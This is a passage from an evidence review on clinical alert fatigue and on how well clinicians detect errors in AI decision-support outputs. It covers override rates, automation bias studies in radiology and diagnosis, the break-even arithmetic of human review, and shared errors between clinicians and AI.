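A more basic limitation is that the researchers compared clinicians' averages without assigning anyone to receive more or fewer alerts. Clinicians whose patients trigger many reminders differ in other ways from those whose patients trigger few. For example, a reminder about cholesterol may be less useful for a patient with five other serious problems. The researchers also did not judge whether individual overrides were appropriate, so their results cannot show how many patients were worse off as a result.

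Interviews give a different picture of desensitisation. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) spoke to 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, and several described clearing alerts by habit. One compared it to "whack-a-mole". Some said they became careful again after making a mistake or changing roles, then slipped back when nothing else went wrong. Others complained that alerts took effort to understand, which is closer to overload. The same doctor can presumably experience both, clicking through familiar alerts and struggling with unfamiliar ones.

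Many of the doctors did not feel fatigued by alerts they recognised at a glance. Dismissing a familiar, irrelevant alert in half a second may be an efficient use of attention, but it becomes dangerous when an important alert looks like the irrelevant ones.

### High override rates and the problem of measurement

The preprint *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts. The pooled override rate was 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

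The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to more than 90% across studies. If clinicians override 800 of every 1,000 alerts, that range means anywhere from about 26 to more than 720 inappropriate overrides. The studies varied in their alerts, patients and standards for a justified override, so they were probably not measuring the same thing. The reasons clinicians enter don't show whether an override was justified either. Among the most common is "Will monitor", which careful and careless physicians could both choose. Only five of the 44 studies examined patient outcomes.

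The measurement problem extends well beyond drug interactions. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one gave a rule for deciding whether alert fatigue is present. That review used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue, which assumes that more alerts produce more fatigue. Only three of the 22 reported how often overrides were appropriate or inappropriate.

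According to Ray and colleagues, a clinician worn down by alerts should reject all types at similarly high rates. If rejection rates vary a lot between types, clinicians are probably still telling them apart, even if they misjudge some. In one study Ray and colleagues discuss, drug-interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides but not the most overrides overall. Clinicians there may have underestimated how serious interactions were, in which case the hospital should make the severity clearer. Treating the problem as fatigue and showing fewer alerts could hide some that patients needed.

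One proposed measure of alert fatigue is a significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline. To meet this demanding standard, a hospital would have to start recording responses when it launches an alert and have someone judge which were appropriate. Together, the New York study and the pooled rate of 79.8% show that clinicians reject a great many alerts and that rejection rises with the number of alerts and repeats, but neither meets this standard.

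### Why alerts for uncommon conditions are mostly false

A high override rate can reflect good judgement, as the Michigan sepsis figures showed. Even a fairly accurate system can produce mostly false alarms when the condition it looks for is uncommon. Accuracy is measured by sensitivity, the percentage of people with the condition whom the system flags, and specificity, the percentage of people without the condition whom it does not flag.

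If 20 of 1,000 patients (2%) have a condition, a system with 80% sensitivity flags 16 of them and misses four. With 90% specificity, it also flags 10% of the 980 patients without the condition, or 98 people. Clinicians then receive 114 alerts, of which 16, or about one in seven, are correct.

Better software helps, but how much depends on how hospitals use it. The table shows the results per 1,000 patients when specificity rises to 99%, and then when a hospital uses the better system to look for a condition ten times rarer.

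| Patients with the condition | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 90% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 2% | 80% | 99% | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| 0.2% | 80% | 99% | 1.6 | 10 | 14% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate by a factor of ten makes most alerts for the original condition correct. If the hospital then screens for the rarer one, the share of correct alerts falls back to one in seven, although clinicians see far fewer alerts in total. Hospitals with more accurate AI are tempted to screen for more and rarer problems, so the share of correct alerts may not rise.

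The chance of a false alert also rises with the number of systems. Suppose a hospital runs ten tools like the original one, each looking for a different condition and making its errors independently. A patient with none of the ten conditions has a 65% chance of setting off at least one false alert. A committee that approved the tools one at a time could have found each acceptable without ever considering their combined false-alert rate.

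Clinicians learn from this experience. Ancker and colleagues cite research on alarms in other settings showing that people tend to respond about as often as the alarms prove worthwhile, a pattern known as probability matching. But responding to one alert in seven helps patients only if clinicians choose the right ones, which means taking the time to examine all 114.

### Emergency doctors and radiologists using AI

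Recent studies give only limited support to the idea that clinicians will pay more attention to a system that is usually right. The idea assumes that they ignore alerts mainly because the alerts are usually wrong. It would apply to an AI system that reads the whole record and explains its advice, if such a system is right more often than a rule that checks two drugs against a list.

*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026), published in Nature Medicine, tested SHAKED in an emergency department. SHAKED is built on several large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. According to a 2026 report by Or Hadar for the Israeli news site ynet, the system is at Rambam hospital and picks up cases that doctors might miss. According to Yesil's *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (2026), the study covered 1,138 patients over four weeks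 in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study.

Physicians also used the software less as their shifts went on. The odds that a physician would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour on duty. If that rate held throughout, a doctor with a 60% chance of using it at the start of a shift would have about a 29% chance four hours later.

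Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue. That could plausibly explain the fall within a shift, but not the fall over four weeks, since shifts did not keep getting longer. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have decided that the tool was seldom worth opening. Their odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that they were choosing where it helped. Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units, so doctors could see little benefit from continuing to use it.

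Other research on long shifts is mixed. *Decision fatigue in the Emergency Department* (2019) compared physicians' decisions across eight-hour shifts and found that they ordered fewer CT scans of the head and abdomen as the shift went on. Their decisions about whether to admit patients did not change, and the researchers concluded that they had no evidence of decision fatigue. *Pharmacy Interventions on Medication Orders Rise With Time on Shift* (2026), a conference abstract about emergency residents, suggests that tiredness affects some of their work. None of this shows directly that doctors review AI outputs less carefully late in a shift. The SHAKED result covers only whether they opened the tool.

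Clinicians may also disagree with AI less over longer periods. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists over five years of using AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and analysed 53,880 scans. When the AI reported no clot, disagreement stayed close to zero among the radiologists who disagreed least, fell steadily and sharply among those in the middle, and fell and then partly recovered among those who disagreed most. This last pattern may mean that those radiologists deferred too much at first and later became more independent.

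Rates of disagreement cannot show whether these radiologists were looking less carefully or had learned when the AI was right, but they do illustrate why findings about alerts may not apply to other outputs. An alert interrupts a clinician who was about to do something else, so the easiest response is to dismiss it. When AI has already written the report or prepared the order, the easiest response is to accept it. A loss of scrutiny would therefore raise the override rate for alerts and lower it for prepared work. A hospital that watches only for rising override rates would miss the loss of scrutiny of prepared work, which trials of automation bias test more directly.

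### AI alerts at Penda Health

The most detailed evidence on clinicians' responses to AI-written alerts comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship. Penda's first AI tool gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) examines the tool's uptake between February and October 2024. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often did not follow correct advice.

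Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, tested its replacement, AI Consult, which checks the record in the background as the clinician fills it in. A green tick means the system has found no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the clinician may open. A red alert marks a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can then change the decision or leave it as it is.

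Setting the threshold for red alerts took repeated testing. Early versions raised them whenever parts of the patient's history were missing, which was reasonable in principle but would have required a style of documentation that did not suit Penda's clinics. In another early version, acknowledging one alert could trigger a new check and another alert, leaving the clinician in a loop of pop-ups.

From January to April 2025, Penda randomly chose about half of its clinicians at 15 clinics to receive the tool. It ran the tool silently for the others, so researchers could compare 39,849 visits with and without visible alerts. At first, seeing the alerts made little difference, and 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved.

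Penda then made the tool faster and began coaching clinicians. It appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool and showed clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The rate of unresolved alerts fell to 20% among clinicians who could see them and stayed at 40% among those who could not. Over the main study period, independent physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with visible alerts. In the first month, before the coaching, the reduction in treatment errors was 4%, which could have been due to chance.

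These clinicians paid more attention over time, the opposite of desensitisation, but they did so under active management and for only a few months. Those who ignored the most red alerts improved at first and then slipped back. The tool also made visits longer. The median visit was 16.4 minutes for clinicians who had it and 13.0 minutes for those who did not, a difference of more than an hour a day for someone who sees 20 patients.

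The colours were informative. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended on red for treatment, 54% of those that ended on yellow and 34% of those that ended on green. Red therefore deserved attention, but a clinician who assumed green meant no treatment error would have been wrong in about a third of cases. Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and much stronger models are now available. OpenAI funded the study and contributed to the analysis.

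*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from a later randomised trial in the same network. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and again randomised clinicians to work with or without AI Consult. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and facilities, the estimated risk of failure was lower with the AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that any benefit was probably modest, although clinicians with the tool recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans.

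An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged about 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

At least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions came from clinicians who had followed some or all of the advice, since clinicians rejected it entirely in only 232 cases. Most of the problem seems to have been partial compliance, such as fixing one of several problems that an alert raised, which would not have been apparent from the 23% override rate alone.

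The red alerts were right far more often than those in the earlier example, where one in seven was right, yet clinicians still responded poorly. False alarms therefore don't fully explain why clinicians ignore alerts. But appropriate advice may not be worth an interruption, and Penda's red alerts were common. In the earlier study, 45% to 50% of visits by clinicians who could not see the alerts would have started with a red alert. The trial did not report whether responses declined from a baseline, so it cannot show that fatigue was the cause. It also added no incentives to use the tool. Together, the two studies suggest that managers' support affects how clinicians respond at least as much as the quality of the advice.

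### Reducing and redesigning alerts

Ancker and colleagues recommend cutting repeated alerts for the same patient. In their data, when a clinician overrode a drug warning the first time, the chance of overriding a later repeat was 99.9%, so suppressing those repeats would lose about one acceptance for every 1,000 suppressed. For reminders about recommended care, the chance was 87.9%, so clinicians accepted about one repeat in eight, perhaps because the first reminder had come at a bad moment. It makes sense to silence repeated drug warnings unless something relevant has changed, such as a dose or a kidney test result. Reminders could come back less often, or at a better time.

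A hospital can also look for the few alerts that produce the most overrides. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, reviewed about 1,500 interruptive alerts at Mayo Clinic, excluding drug-interaction and allergy warnings. Eleven of them produced nearly half of all overrides, and clinicians overrode these 11 about 95% of the time.

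The worst alert warned clinicians that nobody had verified a patient's home medicines. It appeared 303,166 times in six months, and clinicians overrode it 99% of the time. Physicians often received it because they had opened the medicine list before the pharmacist finished checking it, so paying closer attention would not have helped. Another alert, about suicidal thoughts, was triggered by old diagnoses such as depression instead of the reason for the current admission. Staff overrode it 98% of the time, which is worrying because some of those patients may have been at risk. Fixing the trigger would be safer than deleting the alert.

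Some weak alerts are hard to retire for other reasons. Mayo's experts classed four of the eight most persistent problem alerts as regulatory, meaning they existed to meet legal or accreditation requirements. Removing alerts can also bring only modest gains. Simpao and colleagues found that after a children's hospital switched off irrelevant drug-interaction alerts, pharmacists had fewer alerts to override, but their override rate fell only from 93% to 86%.

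Tiering alerts by severity, as Penda does, works only if the top tier stays small. It also requires care with incentives, because a clinic that rewards staff for clearing red alerts gives them a reason to agree with the AI when it is wrong, or to reword a note until the alert disappears without changing the patient's care. It would be better to have someone review a sample of responses and credit justified overrides too, which would also supply the baseline that Ray and colleagues ask for.

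Another option is to send alerts to someone other than the ward staff. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, describes a study by Nahass and colleagues of a system that automatically called a hospital's rapid response team when a score suggested that a patient was deteriorating. Inpatient mortality was lower with the automatic calls, although the study cannot prove that they were the reason. The team also had more calls to answer. If most of these are false alarms, the team could become as tired of alerts as the ward staff were.

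## Do clinicians correct more AI errors than they introduce?

Even careful review of AI outputs can introduce errors as well as correct them, because a clinician may override an output that was right. Whether review corrects more errors than it introduces depends on the clinician's judgement and on how often the AI is right.

### How good a reviewer has to be

Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, the share of its outputs that are right. Let *a* be the chance that the final decision is right when the AI is right, and *c* the chance that the final decision is right when the AI is wrong. The accuracy of the clinician and the AI together is then:

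*pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*

Here *pa* is the share of cases in which the AI was right and the clinician left it right, and (1 − *p*)*c* is the share in which the AI was wrong and the clinician put it right. The AI alone would score *p*. Review therefore beats the AI alone only if *pa* + (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than *p*, which rearranges to:

(1 − *p*)*c* > *p*(1 − *a*)

Clinician review reduces errors only if clinicians correct more errors than they introduce. Reviewers with an *a* of 0.97 change 3% of right outputs to wrong ones. If the AI is right 90% of the time, 1,000 outputs include 900 right ones, and the reviewers change 27 of those to wrong ones. To reduce the total number of errors, they must correct more than 27 of the 100 wrong outputs, so *c* must exceed 0.27. If the AI is right 98% of the time, the reviewers introduce about 29 errors among the 980 right outputs, and there are only 20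 wrong outputs to correct. Even if they corrected all 20, there would be more wrong decisions than the AI would have made alone, so no value of *c* is high enough.

The table gives the share of AI errors that reviewers must correct to break even.

| AI accuracy | Reviewers keep 97% of right outputs | Reviewers keep 99% of right outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | 4% |
| 90% | 27% | 9% |
| 95% | 57% | 19% |
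| 98% | Impossible | 49% |

When the AI is highly accurate, leaving its correct outputs alone matters more than catching most of its errors, so urging clinicians to be more sceptical could easily make results worse. An error also counts as corrected in *c* only if the clinician replaces it with the right answer, so a physician who rejects a wrong diagnosis but substitutes another wrong one has not corrected it.

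### What the arithmetic leaves out

Supporters of review can fairly object that the condition treats all errors as equally bad. If the reviewers of the 98% accurate system correct half of its errors, then in 1,000 cases they correct 10 errors and introduce about 29. They still reduce total harm if the average error they correct is more than about three times as harmful as the average error they introduce. That could easily be true if they stop tenfold overdoses but order some unnecessary blood tests. It is much less likely if they introduce errors by dismissing correct warnings of cancer.

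Clinicians' own knowledge of the patient also raises *c*, because it lets them correct errors that nobody could detect from the record. In most of the experiments below, clinicians lacked this knowledge but also worked without the interruptions of a normal day, so the results could understate or overstate how well review works in practice.

### Wrong suggestions in mammography

Several experiments have measured what clinicians do when an AI system gives them bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying breast images. The radiologists saw a suggested category beside each image, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

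When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were right 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%. In the terms used above, *a* was about 0.8 and *c* ranged from 0.20 to 0.46. The supposed AI was right on 70% of the 40 images. The formula then gives a joint accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced group and 71% for the very experienced, so only the very experienced group roughly matched the accuracy of the suggestions. That group had only five radiologists, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

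The radiologists did not read the images without suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many of the 12 they would have got right alone. A 2026 study led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham made that comparison using a real commercial product. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers interpreted cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with the AI, while cameras tracked their eyes. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, according to *Automation bias in action*, a conference abstract on the study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues.

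On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The readers also fixated on these cases slightly less often, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47, but that change seems too small to explain the whole drop. Some readers presumably looked at a cancer and decided it was harmless because the AI had not marked it.

False alarms did not mislead the readers in the same way. On healthy cases that the AI wrongly flagged, specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so readers made fewer unnecessary recalls than they had alone. The software attached a score to each mark, and a low score may have reassured them. Chen's team concluded that vendors should concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms. But lowering the threshold to catch more cancers also produces more marks, and cases with four or more marks took 34 seconds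 to read, compared with 25 seconds for cases with none.

The AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 test cases, far more often than a radiologist would normally encounter. In ordinary screening, Sweden's MASAI trial randomised about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists (Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*). AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group.

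Automation bias may have led radiologists in MASAI to miss cancers in some women, but if so, the extra cancers found with AI outnumbered those missed. The trial shows that AI improved on radiologists' usual practice. It had no group in which AI read the images alone, so it cannot show whether radiologists using AI did better than the AI would have alone. A colonoscopy trial that Sánchez reviews has the same limitation. In that trial, AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%.

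### Experience and AI training

Clinical experience seems to partly protect people from bad advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Among scans on which the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. These percentages come from just 30 readings per group. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports that radiologists in a Milan study followed deliberately wrong advice about mammograms in around a third of cases. The poor results in the Dratsch experiment are therefore not typical of every setting.

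A larger study found that physicians could resist wrong advice. Orson Xu and colleagues gave nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, an AI tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its answers in plain language. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that when the tool was wrong, laypeople's accuracy fell by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Xu says this is because experts can test an explanation against what they already know, whereas novices may treat the explanation itself as evidence. Even the physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own.

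Qazi and colleagues tested AI-trained physicians in a randomised trial in Pakistan, published in NEJM AI in 2026. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically, according to the trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The physicians then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half of them received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

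*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the AI. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026), citing the published trial, reports that physicians who received the flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower on their overall reasoning and 18 points lower on their leading diagnosis. Both figures are averages over all six cases. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, the reasoning score on those fell by about 28 points.

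The comparison group received correct recommendations, so some of that gap comes from losing good advice rather than from receiving bad advice. A group with no AI would have separated the two effects. The trial also didn't include untrained physicians, so the course may have helped a good deal without removing the problem. GPT-4o is an old model, but that matters less here than usual because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but physicians may not find the remaining ones easier to spot.

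Dratsch has suggested showing the AI's confidence beside its answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial of behavioural prompts with 72 physicians trained in AI.

### Learning from patients' outcomes

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians who follow bad AI advice notice when patients' results contradict it. Across two experiments, 223 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient recovered.

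The labels were unrelated to how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. The 105 physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but they gave it 69.5 for the highly sensitive patients and 51 for the rest.

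The physicians' treatment decisions made the labels look accurate. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the patients labelled highly sensitive would recover, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of them got the drug. A physician who compared recoveries in the two groups would find what the AI had predicted. The physician could discover the mistake only by comparing treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. Hospitals that check an AI system against outcomes could be misled in the same way if its advice affects who gets treated.

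In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, though the correct rating was zero for both. A typical physician left only six or seven of the 30 highly sensitive patients untreated, and so had little opportunity to see that patients recovered just as often without the drug.

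The tasks were artificial. The participants came from an online survey platform, were doctors by their own report, and knew nothing about each patient beyond the label. Nobody told them whether the AI had been validated, so many may reasonably have assumed that it had. The researchers had found the same pattern in an earlier study of the general public that did not explicitly attribute the labels to AI, so physicians may put too much faith in classifications of any kind. Still, the results give less reason to expect that clinicians will learn to distrust a faulty system just by using it.

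### Pathologists with ten seconds to decide

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied estimates of the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, which pathologists usually make by eye. The 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, made this estimate for 20 images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with suggestions from a working AI system, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

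AI made the estimates more accurate on average. The typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But laboratories often need to know whether a sample passes a threshold, such as the 25% of tumour cells required for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, a participant switched to the AI's side of that threshold. These switches corrected 29 errors and introduced 38.

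An estimate can move closer to the truth and still fall on the wrong side of a threshold. If the true figure is 27%, a pathologist who changes an estimate from 40% to 24% reduces the error from 13 percentage points to 3 but wrongly rules out the test. Whether the AI helped these pathologists therefore depends on how the laboratory uses the estimate.

The 38 new errors amount to 7% of AI-assisted estimates. The rate would be higher if it counted only the images the AI got wrong, since only those could mislead anyone. Some of the switches in both directions may also be ordinary inconsistency, because people rarely give exactly the same answer when they repeat an estimate after two weeks. A control group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how many.

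Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent (there were 19 with the countdown and 19 without it), but they were larger under pressure, missing the true value by an average of 27.8 percentage points instead of 19.4. Participants also gave the AI's suggestion more weight with the countdown, moving on average slightly more than halfway from their own earlier estimate towards the AI's, compared with slightly less than halfway without it. With so few errors in each group, the difference in size is only suggestive, and an on-screen countdown is not much like the pressure of a heavy caseload of slides. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

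### Clinicians with AI compared with AI alone

Experiments that plant wrong advice can estimate *c*, but they do not show whether review is worthwhile, because the researchers decide how often the AI is wrong. To find out whether it is, researchers need to compare clinicians who use an AI system with the same system working alone.

The broadest evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Emanuel and his co-authors used in their argument for autonomous AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises its results in standard deviations, which allow different experiments to be compared. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them produced a gain of 0.46 when the person was better than the AI at the task and a loss of 0.54 when the AI was better.

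This pattern fits the arithmetic, since a better AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers that a reviewer might wrongly change. At least 20 of the 106 experiments were in medicine, according to Medical Economics, which also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that reached a similar conclusion. But the pooled results do not establish that a loss is inevitable, because the experiments used many tasks and many ways of combining people with AI, and a poor design can waste a good reviewer's contribution.

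Two trials that used the same diagnostic cases show how much design could matter. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomised 50 US physicians to diagnose up to six written cases with or without GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Both groups could also use conventional references. Graders scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

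Every surviving transcript from the GPT-4 group showed that the physicians had used the tool. One likely reason for the gap is that the researchers had carefully developed the prompt for the model working alone, while the physicians wrote their own. If so, the physicians were reviewing worse answers than the ones that scored 92%. The trial reflected a realistic situation, in which a hospital gives physicians a chatbot and little guidance, but it was a poor test of how well physicians review AI answers.

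Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate*, tried a more structured arrangement with 70 physicians. They gave GPT-4 detailed instructions to analyse each case, compare its answer with the physician's, point out disagreements and comment on each diagnosis. Some physicians saw the AI's analysis first. Others had to answer first and could revise their answer after seeing the analysis.

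Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 85% when they saw the AI's answer before giving their own, and 82% when they saw it afterward. Among those who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's answer. Improvements outnumbered new errors by more than four to one, but only in comparison with the physicians' own first answers. The AI alone averaged 87% (median about 90%). Neither group of physicians using the AI scored higher than that, though the differences were not significant and the AI-only score came from just 30 answers.

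Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the earlier trial to their design. The design probably explains much of it, since the cases and scoring were the same and the AI alone did about equally well in both trials. However, far fewer participants in their study were new to generative AI, which may also have helped. The researchers call their study exploratory and note that written cases may favour the AI, because nobody has to take a history or examine the patient. They also say that judging the tool's safety would require estimating how often it makes decisions worse and how much harm this is likely to cause.

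*RareLens* (2026) found a similar result with a newer system, a language model for rare diseases. Assistance from the model substantially improved physicians' performance, but they still performed worse than the model alone. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) analysed 227 radiologists and found that their average accuracy was only 0.52 percentage points higher with AI. Radiologists who were more accurate without AI tended to gain less from it.

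The evidence from written cases is therefore much stronger that AI helps physicians than that physicians are an effective check on AI. GPT-4 is far weaker than the systems available in late 2026. If *p* has risen since these trials, reviewers today have less room to improve results on similar cases, unless they have also become much better at recognising when to leave an answer alone.

### Why a second reader must make different errors

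Even an excellent clinician cannot improve an AI system's decisions if the two get the same cases wrong. Amoei and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary hospital that checks 1,000 cases. Only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the AI is wrong in 60, and both are wrong in 15. The clinician's accuracy is therefore 90.5% and the AI's is 92.5%.

In 140 of these cases, either the clinician or the AI is right and the other is wrong. A reviewer who always chose the right answer in those cases would reach 98.5% accuracy overall. But the AI is right in 80 of the 140, so a reviewer has to choose correctly in more than 80 of them, or 57%, to do better than accepting every AI answer. If the clinician had instead also been wrong in all 75 cases the AI got wrong, the clinician would never have been right when the AI was wrong. Review could then only lower accuracy or leave it unchanged, unless considering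 both answers led the clinician to one that neither had reached alone.

If two readers' errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven of the 1,000 cases (9.5% of 7.5%). In the imaginary hospital, both were wrong in 15, about twice as many. Some overlap is normal because some cases are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 software experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together much more often than expected by chance. They also cite a study of 2,133 written cases in which language models' errors differed more from physicians' errors than from one another's. This is one reason to have a clinician check the output instead of a second AI system.

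In the mammography study from Nottingham, unaided readers found 71% of the cancers that the AI missed, so they could have caught many of its misses. But they correctly cleared only 21% of the healthy cases that it wrongly flagged, so most of its false alarms were on images that also looked suspicious to them. These proportions may not hold in ordinary screening because the researchers assembled the test set for the study.

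Once the readers could see the AI's marks, they found only 39% of the cancers it had missed. A hospital that tested its radiologists and its software separately would therefore overestimate how well each would catch the other's errors. A physician's answer can also influence the AI's. Everett and colleagues examined a sample of 58 cases and found that GPT-4's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 3% of cases when it answered first and 48% when it answered second, despite explicit instructions to disregard the physician's answer. Its agreement is therefore not fully independent confirmation of the physician's diagnoses.

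The clinician and the AI can assess each case separately, with neither seeing the other's answer until both have finished. Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, and that a second clinician settle disagreements. In their example, about 14% of cases would need this extra review. Separate assessment would also remove much of the time saving that leads hospitals to buy AI. Everett and colleagues found no overall benefit from making the physician go first, and physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Protecting a clinician's independence may therefore reduce accuracy somewhat when the AI is usually right.

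Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to measure how often a system and clinicians make the same errors on the hospital's own cases before adopting it, and to repeat the test with clinicians using the system. They suggest rejecting a system if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance, with a separate, stricter limit for errors that could cause serious harm. They also propose a new audit after every significant change, because an update could raise a model's average accuracy but make it less useful to clinicians if its remaining errors shift to cases that clinicians also get wrong.

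The proposal is conceptual, and the researchers who made it know of no hospital that has published such a comparison. The test would also need many cases. At the error rates in their example, even a clinician and an AI whose errors were independent would pass in only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases. With 20,000 cases, each checked against a reliable diagnosis, they would pass in 60%. Few hospitals could run an audit that large once, let alone repeat it after every update to the AI.

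## Can clinicians catch errors in AI-drafted notes and messages?

Checking an AI-written note takes more work than answering an alert, because the clinician has to look for missing facts as well as false ones. Ambient scribes listen to a consultation and write it up, and other tools draft replies to patients' online portal messages. Many hospitals and clinics now ask clinicians to read each draft before signing or sending it.

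### Invented facts and missing facts

Suppose a patient tells her doctor that penicillin gives her a rash and that her chest has hurt since yesterday. If the note lists the chest pain as lasting a week, the doctor can find the error by comparing that sentence with the conversation. But if the note leaves out the penicillin rash, every sentence in it may be true, so the doctor will find the omission only by remembering the rash or going back through the conversation.

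To find facts missing from a draft, a reviewer has to start from the source and check that the draft includes them. A reviewer who reads only the draft can notice omissions only from memory. Invented facts do appear in the draft, but fluent writing makes them harder to spot because a false sentence reads just like the true ones around it. Unlike an ignored alert, which changes nothing, a draft that a clinician signs without reading becomes part of the patient's record.

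### Four planted errors in patient messages

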